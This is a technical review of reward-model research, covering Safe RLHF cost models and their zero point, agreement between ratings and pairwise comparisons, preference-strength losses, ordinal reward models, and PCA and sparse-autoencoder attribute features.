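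−log σ(C(h) − C(m)) − log σ(s<sub>h</sub>C(h)) − log σ(s<sub>m</sub>C(m))

where s is +1 if the rater labelled the reply harmful and −1 if safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss, and the other two penalise costs on the wrong side of zero.

Suppose h is harmful and has a cost of 1.5, while m is safe and has a cost of 0.5. The costs are in the correct order, so the comparison term is only 0.31, but m's cost has the wrong sign, so its label term is 0.97. The total loss is 1.49. Subtracting 1 from both costs reduces the total to 1.26 without changing the comparison term. The labels therefore determine the constant offset in the costs, which the comparison term does not constrain.

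Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as further comparisons, each against a virtual reply that lies on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a reply with cost C is more harmful than this virtual reply is σ(C − 0) = σ(C), which is the probability in the label term for a harmful reply. The virtual reply resembles the reference replies that Wang and colleagues used as anchors, except that nobody has to write it.

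Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training, starting from Alpaca-7B. The sign of the predicted cost matched the raters' label for 95.6% of test replies in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. From the second round onwards, the data included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies, which may explain the drop. A cost model trained and tested on data from all three rounds matched the label for 85.8% of replies. The cost models ordered pairs correctly less often, in 70% to 76% of cases.

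Training then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Raters judged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the model's replies after the third round. A limit on the average still allows some replies with positive costs, as long as enough others have negative ones.

Other researchers have since used the cost model as a satisfaction check. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a reply as safe if its cost is at most zero, but cautions that the model may be inaccurate on some data. *SEDATE* (2026) uses the cost model and a separate classifier to assess safety. It compares average costs before and after an intervention, so its main measure doesn't depend on where zero lies.

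### Can comparisons outweigh the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can push the cost of safe replies into the unsafe range. Raters who judge k replies to a prompt produce k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five replies have five labels and ten comparisons. When both replies in a pair are safe, the comparison loss still raises the cost of the slightly more harmful one, and Pandit and colleagues think many such comparisons could outweigh its "safe" label.

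They illustrate this with two safe replies. The milder one has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has an unknown cost C. If N comparisons rank the second reply as more harmful and its label counts K times, the terms that depend on C are

−N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

N/K = σ(C)(1 + e<sup>C + 0.9</sup>)

For C = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2. With k replies, the ratio of comparisons to labels is (k − 1)/2, which reaches 2 at k = 5. So with five replies, the loss would give a safe reply a positive cost.

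But the example depends on holding the milder reply's cost at −0.9. In training, both its label and the comparison would push that cost down. Costs of −10 and −5, for example, would fit both labels and the comparison almost perfectly. Ranking two safe replies doesn't inherently conflict with calling both safe, because costs have no lower limit.

The ratio is also wrong for the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their formula includes both replies' labels for every pair, so a reply that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times. This makes N equal to K for the second reply, and the best value of C is −0.45, halfway between the milder reply's cost and zero. An earlier version of the loss, in *BeaverTails* (2023), averaged the label terms over single replies, which gives them half as much weight. That would be just enough to make C positive in the example if the other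 cost stayed at −0.9. The relative weight of the comparisons does not grow with the number of replies in either version.

Ranking could still distort the zero if something limits the size of the costs, or if the comparisons contradict the labels. Pandit and colleagues have evidence on whether it does so in practice. They tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled replies from its test data, along with a classifier they had trained on the labels in the corresponding training data.

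| Model | Safe replies classed as safe | Harmful replies classed as harmful | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
| Classifier | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracies of 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported. A model that catches every harmful reply but also flags nine in ten safe ones may rank replies well but have its zero point in the wrong place. Trying other thresholds on the same replies would test this.

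The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons. Pandit and colleagues built their classifier on Llama 2 7B Chat, which was already safety-trained, while Dai and colleagues used models from the previous Llama generation. Pandit and colleagues also blame the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words. In one of their examples, a reply refuses to help someone trick their way into government databases and calls the practice dangerous and unethical. The cost model gives this refusal a cost of 0.70, which classifies it as harmful. A classifier could learn the same sensitivity from labels alone, so this problem is separate from the use of comparisons.

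In another test, a human expert checked the replies that each model had passed as safe. Of 1,000 replies by the Safe RLHF language model, the classifier passed 786, and the expert judged 714 of those safe (91%). The cost model passed 94, and the expert judged 86 of those safe (91%). For hindsight relabelling, "safe" labels from the two models would therefore be about equally reliable, but the cost model would supply far fewer.

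### What a plain classifier gives up

For their full method, Pandit and colleagues drop the harmlessness comparisons and train the classifier on 2,500 replies they selected themselves, each labelled safe or harmful. The classifier returns a probability of harm. Many of the examples contain sensitive words in harmless contexts, so the classifier has to learn to distinguish sensitive words from actual harm.

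They also replace Safe RLHF's adjustable penalty for harm with a fixed one. They test the two changes separately and together on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Human evaluators judged 57.0% of the replies safe with the original method, 67.5% with the new penalty, 71.0% with the classifier, and 91.5% with both. So the classifier helps by itself, but most of the total gain appears only when the new penalty is added.

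Dai and colleagues had found the opposite. Using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than using their combined cost model. They argue that comparisons give training a direction, while the labels show when to stop. If a language model's replies to a prompt are all clearly harmful, a classifier will give them all a probability of harm close to 1, so training gets little signal to favor the least harmful. The results may differ because of the classifiers and training data, since neither experiment tests the other's classifier.

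The probability also measures how certain the classifier is, not how bad the reply is. A mildly rude reply and instructions for a poison could both receive 0.99. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels don't capture degrees of harm, and suggest severity scales as a remedy. Losing the degree of harm matters for training that has to improve replies gradually, but less if the developer only needs a satisfaction check.

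### What each zero costs and means

A rejection option adds the least work for raters of these anchors, because they have already read both replies. It provides two labels when the rater rejects the pair and one when the rater picks a reply. If raters reject 17% of pairs, this averages 1.17 labels per pair. Rho and Lee point out that very rare rejections contribute little information about acceptability. Labelling every reply provides two labels per pair, but the rater has to check both replies against a standard, which in Safe RLHF means 14 categories of harm. A plain classifier needs the labels but no comparisons, so the work it requires depends mainly on how many unusual cases the labelled sample has to cover.

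The zero point set by a rejection option varies between prompts by design. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about a factual question than a creative one, and their score measures a reply against the standard that suits its prompt. This works well for a goal such as "acceptable answer to this request", but not for a fixed goal such as "contains no false medical claims", because a rater might let a false claim pass in a short story. Safe RLHF applies the same written list to every prompt, so its labels suit fixed goals better.

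A written standard still depends on who wrote it. Pandit and colleagues label any reply as harmful if it contains information that could help someone with bad intentions, whatever the user wanted. In one of their examples, a user asks how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance. The reply suggests secret codes and virtual private networks, and they label it "unsafe". Many people would disagree, so a success label from this classifier means that a reply is safe by an unusually strict definition.

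Raters also apply the same instructions differently, so the score's zero point reflects the mix of strict and lenient raters in the sample. As with pooled preferences, the same score could mean that 60% of raters would always accept a reply or that every rater would accept it 60% of the time. Narrower questions may reduce the problem. In Safe RLHF, raters agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on a single overall preference, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged these separately.

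The standard can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies votes between pairs of language models, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. The share of "both are bad" votes rose. Measured changes in prompts, models and interface explain part of the rise, and the study attributes the rest to the judges. This evidence is indirect, because the unexplained part would also include the effects of any unmeasured changes. A developer who wants to combine votes from different years could test for drift more directly by asking new raters to judge a sample of old pairs. If the new raters reject more pairs than the original raters did, a reply would have to be better to count as a success now than it did then.

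## Whether ratings and comparisons agree

Safe RLHF trains its cost model on both labels and comparisons, which works best if raters apply the same standard in both. They may not, because someone who reads vaccine reply A alone may check it against the prompt, while someone who reads it beside B may mainly notice how the two differ. A label derived from a comparison could then conflict with how people would rate the output on its own.

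In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons agree by collecting both for the same replies. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, wrote five replies to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated replies individually from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. Crowd workers judged a sample of 500 pairs, with four people rating each reply and four comparing each pair. The instructions for rating and for comparing both mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

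The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons. A reply rated 5 beats one rated 4, and equal ratings count as a tie. The table shows how often the converted ratings matched the direct comparisons.

| Outcome | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in only one | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

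Ratings and comparisons therefore disagreed on about 59% of pairs for humans and 58% for GPT-3.5. If the two methods' answers had been unrelated, with the same shares of ties and wins, they would have disagreed on about 67% of pairs for humans and 62% for GPT-3.5.

Ties account for about three quarters of the disagreement between human ratings and comparisons, and many of them are harmless. In 27.5% of the human pairs, the ratings were equal but the comparison produced a winner. These judgements are compatible, since two replies can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better. Equal ratings are common because ratings bunch together, with about 80% of replies scoring above 4. The other disagreements are harder to reconcile. In 17.5% of the human pairs, the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie, and in 14.2% the lower-rated reply won. When both methods produced a winner, the winners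 differed about a third of the time.

Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between people, since different workers did the rating and the comparing. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, they found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the human ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time, so the raters disagreed with the comparers about as much as the comparers disagreed with each other. Combined answers from several people should be more stable than one person's, so whether people rate or compare may still matter, but the effect is smaller than the 59% figure suggests.

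GPT-3.5 did both tasks, so differences between people can't explain its results. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 50% of pairs in a smaller test. In another test, annotators rated both replies side by side from 1 to 7, and these ratings implied a different result from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the other reply may therefore change the judgement even when the rater still gives a number, although ruling out noise would require repeating the separate ratings.

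A comparison can produce the wrong goal label. In one example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules about its length and the names in it. Neither reply contained a blank. People who read the replies separately rated the first about 4 and the second about 2, mostly because of the broken rules. But two of the three people who compared them chose the second, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle while the first was boring. If the goal is to follow the instructions, the reply that won the comparison is the worse example. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people reward dense replies when rating and accuracy when comparing. Here, most people chose the denser reply when comparing, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

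### Effects on trained models

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, leaving out ties. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new instructions, and human judges compared the chosen replies with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared the replies directly, randomly chosen Alpaca replies won 33.9% of the time, those chosen by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those chosen by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people rated the replies separately, the ratings-trained model's choices beat random replies by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model's by 4.3. The comparison-trained model therefore had a clear lead only when people compared replies directly.

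With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, each model won under the method used to collect its training data. The ratings-trained model led by 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings, and the comparison-trained model led by 47.3% to 43.9% under comparisons. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both models with the same loss, so the difference comes from the judgements themselves. However, GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data, so the reward models may partly have learned its tendencies under each method. The human evaluation avoids this problem but shows a clear difference only under comparisons.

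### Ratings and preferences from the same raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* had the same people rate and compare replies. They scored each of two replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both replies.

For each pair, the developers averaged the three most similar answers and removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. The remaining preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found. But the raters had just scored both replies with both in view, so they had a strong reason to prefer the one with the higher score. The correlation doesn't show how they would have judged either reply alone. Even with both replies in view,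 raters consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

Because the prompts and replies were the same, the developers could compare reward models trained on the two kinds of data. They trained the models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model picks the better of two replies.

| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
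|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The best model of each kind scored about the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Combining the two kinds of data added 0.7 points, and extrapolating the resulting change in the model's parameters raised the score to 94.1. The developers used RewardBench scores to choose learning rates and versions of each model, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful.

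The models differ far more in what their scores mean. The ratings-trained model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. The best combined model gave the RewardBench replies scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a reply scored at −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. This model had started from the ratings-trained one, and the later training steps improved its ranking, but its scores no longer followed the 0-to-4 scale. The developers therefore recommend ratings-trained models for filtering data by an absolute threshold.

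### Attribute goals taken directly from ratings

The developers call their five-attribute model a SteerLM Regression model. Its final layer produces one number per attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings.

Data of this kind includes a score for each attribute, so nobody has to infer the attributes from a choice. For example, raters might give vaccine reply A a 1 for both correctness and complexity, and reply B a 4 for both. Each reply's scores can be used directly as labels for the attribute goals it achieved, and the trained model can predict similar scores for unrated replies.

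Attribute ratings don't determine how much each attribute matters to overall quality. To combine the five predicted ratings into one score, the developers searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench itself. The combined score still performed slightly worse than the model trained on helpfulness alone. Not knowing the right weights matters less for attribute goals, because the user chooses which attributes to ask for.

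Raters' preferences would have been a poor source for some of these labels. The developers used a language model to analyze the written justifications for the preferences and found that 61.4% discussed correctness, but only 8.0% discussed complexity or simplicity. The ratings include a complexity score for every reply, whether or not complexity affected which reply the rater preferred.

### Converting ratings into preferences and back

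Subtracting one response's rating from another's gives a preference, but this can discard useful distinctions. HelpSteer2-Preference converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used them in place of the direct preferences. The combined reward model scored 92.9 instead of 93.7, no better than the ratings-trained model it started from. This is unsurprising, because the starting model had already learned from the same ratings.

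Converted pairs also did worse than direct preferences for training a language model with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 32.6% with converted pairs and 40.4% with direct preferences, compared with 38.1% before training. Converted pairs can't include a preference between two replies with the same rating, even though raters often preferred one of them.

Converting a comparison back into ratings has no unique answer. On a scale from 0 to 4, ten pairs of whole-number ratings rate the first reply higher. Even if a developer knows that the gap is one point, the ratings could be 4 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 1, or 1 and 0. If success requires at least a 3, both replies succeed in the first case, only the preferred reply succeeds in the second, and neither succeeds in the other two.

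### What preference strength adds

A grade such as "much better" gives some information about the distance between two replies. HelpSteer2-Preference codes the three grades as m = 1, 2 or 3 and tests two ways of using them. The margin loss is

−log σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub> − m)

and the weighted loss is

−m log σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>)

where r<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>l</sub> are the scores of the winner and the loser. The margin loss pushes the model towards larger gaps for stronger preferences. The weighted loss treats a "much better" pair as if it occurred three times in the data. Suppose a winner rated "much better" leads by 1. The margin loss is about 2.13, although the order is already correct, while the weighted loss is about 0.94. If the winner trails by 3 instead, the margin loss is about 6.0 and the weighted loss about 9.1, so the weighted version concentrates more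 on serious mistakes.

Both losses still depend only on the difference between the scores, so strength doesn't fix a success threshold.

The instructions to raters can give the grades some absolute meaning, however. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters should choose "slightly better" only if the replies don't differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. Two such replies should either both pass or both fail a standard based on these qualities, which is the kind of information that helped Tate and colleagues' classifier. But the grade doesn't show whether they pass or fail. "Much better" applies when one reply is correct and the other isn't, but also when both are correct and one is far more readable. A developer who treats every "much better" pair as a success and a failure would create false labels.

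### When discarding strength improves a ranking

Strength can even make a ranking worse. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove this for a model in which a graded comparison has an outcome k. Its sign shows which item won, and its size, from 1 to K, shows how strongly. If γ is the true difference between the two items' scores, then

P(k) ∝ exp(φ(sign(k)γ) + ψ(k))

where φ increases with the score difference, and ψ determines how often raters use each grade. Because φ depends only on the sign of k and ψ is the same for either winner, the true difference affects who wins but not how strong the preference is once the winner is known. Strength is therefore pure noise in this model.

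Suppose 60% of raters prefer the better item, and every rater is equally likely to report a strength of 1 or 3, whichever item they choose. With 100 votes, a normal approximation gives about a 2% chance that the worse item wins if each vote counts equally. If votes are weighted by strength, the chance is about 3.5%, because a few strong votes can outweigh a larger number of weak ones.

Xu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties and items are ranked by adding up votes, counting wins recovers the order more reliably than adding up preference strengths once there are enough comparisons. As the number of comparisons grows, the ratio of the error rate from counting wins to the error rate from adding up strengths approaches zero. In simulations with two items, adding up strengths did better when there were few comparisons, and counting wins needed more comparisons to overtake it when the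 items were closer in quality.

They also tested the idea on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, using films with at least 200 ratings. They formed graded comparisons by taking the difference between each user's ratings of two films. They then used 70% of the comparisons to rank each pair of films and predicted the rest. Counting wins was more accurate than adding up rating differences at predicting which film other users preferred. This test somewhat favours counting wins, because it scores only the direction of each preference. If most users slightly prefer one film and a minority strongly prefers the other, the majority's choice will give more correct predictions.

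In HelpSteer2-Preference, stronger preferences went with larger differences in helpfulness, which doesn't fit the assumption about strength well. Weighting by strength also raised the reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7. These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who study repeated votes on the same items, because a reward model learns from many different pairs with a few judgements each. A developer can check whether stronger preferences are more consistent across raters before deciding whether to discard the strength grades.

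### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from comparisons but expresses its judgement as a rating. It reads one prompt and one reply, then assigns a probability to each whole number from 1 to 9. For a pair, the probability that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ<sub>s</sub> p<sub>A</sub>(s) × P(B's rating is below s)

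where p<sub>A</sub>(s) is the probability that A's rating is s. If A has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and B is certain to get a 6, then A wins with probability 0.6. Training increases this probability for the reply that raters preferred. The final score is the average of the nine ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

A fixed scale doesn't by itself make the ratings absolute. Raising all of A's and B's ratings by one leaves the probability at 0.6. Training also pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1, even if both replies are good.

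The researchers anchor the scale by labelling replies "good", "normal" or "bad", which correspond to ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. If both replies in a pair are bad, training encourages the model to rate the preferred reply above the other but keep both between 1 and 3. When the labels differ, restricting each reply to its range would give the model no incentive to separate the ratings further, so the method counts more combinations of ratings as correct. It can also use pairs without these labels, so developers don't have to label the whole dataset.

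Even without the labels, a version with 32 billion parameters usually scored 100 replies that experts had chosen as good above 5, and 100 they had chosen as bad below 5. The language model may already have associated these numbers with quality before the comparison training. The experts also chose clear cases, whereas a success threshold has to separate borderline ones. With the labels added, most of the good replies scored between 7 and 9, and most of the bad ones between 1 and 3.

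On RewardBench, the labels made the model worse at ranking but better at absolute judgement. The share of pairs it ordered correctly fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, but its accuracy in a separate test based on the three quality levels rose from 81.0% to 90.9%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

### Why a better order doesn't provide a threshold

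The best reply in a batch may still be bad. In a test on role-playing prompts with five to ten replies each, the strongest 7-billion-parameter version of the ordinal model gave its highest score to a good reply 55.8% of the time and to a bad one 40.7% of the time. The model probably misranked some of these batches, but even a perfect ranking would put a bad reply first if every reply in the batch were bad.

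Ranking accuracy cannot detect this, because it measures only whether better replies score above worse ones. Xu and colleagues require the items' scores to add up to zero so that their model has a unique solution. A positive score therefore means that an item is better than the average of the set, however good or bad that average is.

A reliable order reduces the number of absolute judgements needed to find a threshold. Ten replies to one prompt have 1,024 possible combinations of success and failure labels, but if their order is known, only eleven remain, from no successes to ten. Someone who repeatedly judges the middle reply among those still unlabelled can find the dividing line with at most four absolute judgements, though the same score may not mark the line for the next prompt.

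## Recovering attribute scores from overall preferences

Most preference datasets contain only overall choices, without attribute ratings like those in HelpSteer2-Preference. But if raters usually choose the simpler of two replies, a regression can extract some information about simplicity from their choices.

The basic method describes each reply by a list of features, subtracts one list from the other, and predicts the choice from the difference. With two features, simplicity (s) and accuracy (a), the model uses the weighted differences introduced earlier:

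P(A preferred to B) = σ(w<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>(a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>))

In this Bradley–Terry model, a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the developer fits the weights to the raters' choices. Suppose vaccine reply A has a simplicity of 4 and an accuracy of 1, and reply B has the reverse. If the weights are 0.8 for simplicity and 0.5 for accuracy, A's score is higher than B's by 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.9, so the model predicts that 71% of raters will pick A.

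The weights measure how strongly a difference in each attribute affects the choice. They don't show how simple or accurate either reply is, because those scores are inputs to the regression and must be measured first. They also don't show whether an accuracy of 1 is enough to achieve the goal, because the model uses only the differences between scores.

The pairs also limit which weights the regression can estimate. If the two replies in every pair are about equally accurate, the choices can't reveal how much raters care about accuracy.

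### When two attributes rise together

Suppose the longer reply in each pair is also the more accurate one, and its leads in length and accuracy are equal when measured on suitable scales. If reply A leads by d on both attributes, the difference in overall scores is (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>)d, where w<sub>1</sub> is the weight for accuracy and w<sub>2</sub> the weight for length. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all make this difference d, so they fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

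They disagree about a new pair in which one reply is more accurate by 1 but also shorter by 1.

| Weight for accuracy | Weight for length | Predicted chance that the more accurate reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% |

Real attributes are rarely this closely linked, but a strong correlation still makes the weights hard to estimate. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.95, a linear regression needs about ten times as many pairs to estimate each weight as precisely as it would with uncorrelated attributes, and logistic regression behaves similarly. Pairs in which the shorter reply is the more accurate one are especially useful, because they help show whether accuracy or length explains the preference.

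A developer may also fail to measure the attribute that matters. If the regression includes length but not accuracy, the weight for length reflects some of accuracy's influence, and the output doesn't show this.

### Principal components as reward heads

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, let a language model supply the features. Internally, a language model represents a prompt and reply as a long list of numbers called an embedding, with 2,048 numbers in Gemma 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model's final layer, or reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Luo and colleagues' Decomposed Reward Models replace this single head with many:

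1. For each pair, the program subtracts the rejected reply's embedding from the preferred reply's embedding.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.
3. Each direction becomes a reward head, which can give any single reply a score.
4. For a new user, the program tests the heads on a few of the user's own comparisons and combines them, giving more weight to those that predict the choices well.

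In the last step, a head's weight is proportional to e<sup>−L</sup>, where L is its average comparison loss on the user's examples. Two heads with losses of 0.3 and 1.1 would receive weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

PCA makes almost no use of which reply won. Swapping the winner and loser reverses the direction of the difference vector but leaves it on the same line, and Luo and colleagues note that the sign of each component is arbitrary. The components therefore describe how replies differ, and the user's examples supply most of the information about what to prefer.

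Luo and colleagues argue that PCA and preference learning nevertheless find related directions. They assume that the embedding differences average to zero, approximate the training objective for small score differences, and conclude that the best head w satisfies

Σw = (2λ/c)w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ is a positive penalty on large weights, and c is a constant from the approximation. A principal component satisfies an equation of this form, with its variance in place of 2λ/c. But the approximation is 1 − σ(x) ≈ 1/2 − x/4, so c = −1/4 and 2λ/c is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense because if the differences average to zero, winners don't differ from losers in any consistent direction. The derivation therefore doesn't support the method, and the evidence for it comes from its experiments.

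Luo and colleagues extracted heads from 550,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench and RPR, a dataset whose comparisons concern named attributes such as humour and scientific rigour. They set the weights of 100 heads using 15 examples for each RewardBench category and five for each RPR attribute. The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly. The random heads point in random directions, but their weights were set using the same examples. Their figure is for the better of two ways of generating them.

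| Test and base reward model | Single trained head | Random heads | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma 2B | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| RPR, Llama 3 8B | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

Principal components did best in all four cases. But with Gemma, random heads achieved about 70% of the principal components' improvement over the single head. Much of that gain therefore came from adapting to the user's examples, which the single head never saw. With Llama, random heads achieved about a third of the improvement on RPR and none on RewardBench.

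The results also don't show that each head measures one attribute. In the Gemma model, head 9 ordered 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the single trained head, but it also tied for the best result on user-friendliness. Head 12 was best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity. A high score from head 9 could reflect humour, friendliness or another trait that often accompanies both. Picking the best of 100 heads on the test pairs also inflates the scores somewhat. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 pairs, the best would typically get about 64% right.

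Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head to identify its attribute, and that the method doesn't control which attribute a head represents. PCA can also mix correlated attributes. If accuracy and length have equal variance and a positive correlation below 1, the two components are their sum and their difference. One head would then reward long, accurate replies and the other short, accurate ones, so neither would measure accuracy alone.

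### Features with descriptions in words

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to find features that people can name. They also start from the difference between two replies' embeddings, but they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for the average pair. A feature's value is positive if the first reply has more of it and negative if the second does. The method assumes that two replies usually differ in only a few ways that a person would notice.

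A language model then reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the two replies differ, for example that one uses emojis. To check the description, another language model reads 300 other pairs and picks the reply in each that fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these choices correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Across seven preference datasets, an average of 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed this check. When Movva and colleagues used principal components instead, only 4.9 of 32 passed. Many of the heads in Decomposed Reward Models may therefore have no simple description, although the two studies used different embeddings. The descriptions of the autoencoder's features are also approximate. Their correlation with the feature values averaged 0.33, so a developer who used a feature's value as a score for the described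 attribute would mislabel many replies.

Finally, the researchers estimate each feature's effect on raters' choices with a regression that also includes the difference in length between the replies. This prevents a feature from getting credit just because it makes replies longer. But each regression contains only one feature besides length, so two features that occur together can both get credit for the same choices.

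A separate regression on all the features together measured how much of the raters' behaviour they explain. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share varied from 93% for Chatbot Arena to 30% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

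Raters' explanations provide some further support. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. For the vaccine pair, the method might detect that A is informal and B technical, but it would probably miss A's false claim.

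The features also depend on how the developers generated the replies. Raters for Community Alignment and PRISM, another dataset, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled replies from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refuses. Community Alignment asked one model for replies with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. In either dataset, raters' choices can't show how they feel about an attribute that doesn't vary between replies.

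### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The same attribute can help a reply in one dataset and hurt it in another. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers a reply's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's dialogues, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in Anthropic's dialogues. Pooling these datasets would create the hidden context described earlier.

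Raters within one dataset can disagree too. In Community Alignment, the average weight for writing in paragraphs instead of lists is −0.37, which suggests a clear preference for lists. But the standard deviation across raters is 0.42, and Movva and colleagues estimate that about 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

Hindsight relabelling doesn't depend on whether raters liked an attribute. An informal reply that lost its comparison is still a correct example for the goal "write informally". A developer needs a reliable measurement of informality, but whether its weight is positive or negative doesn't matter.

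A weight can also reflect something other than the attribute in the description. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centre or left. In the examples Movva and colleagues inspected, the rejected replies raised sustainability when it wasn't relevant. One told a beginner who wanted to build a website to consider the site's environmental impact first. Raters probably objected to the irrelevance, but a reward model trained on these pairs might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues caution that their features predict choices but don't necessarily cause them.

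They also tested whether editing the data would change a model trained on it. They took the Arena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, in which raters had mostly preferred unsafe content to a refusal, and swapped the winner and loser in each pair. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on the data with 1,000 pairs swapped got 46.2% right, with no significant loss in the other categories.

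This shows that the feature can locate examples that strongly affect a reward model, but it doesn't show why raters preferred the unsafe replies. The standard that refusing was correct came from the researchers rather than the data, much as a success threshold has to come from the developer.

### Synthetic pairs that differ in one attribute

A developer can reduce confounding by creating pairs that differ in only one attribute. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar et al., 2025) does this for 19 attributes, including formality, humour, empathy and values such as tradition and security.

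The researchers used the large language model Llama 3 405B to rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of each attribute, trying to keep the meaning and the other attributes the same. They took 100 comments from each of 680 communities, which gave 340,000 rewrites per attribute. Each comment's five versions form ten pairs, for a total of 680,000 pairs per attribute. For each attribute, they trained a small model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss to give the version with more of the attribute a higher score. On new synthetic pairs, these attribute predictors chose the right version at least 98% of the time.

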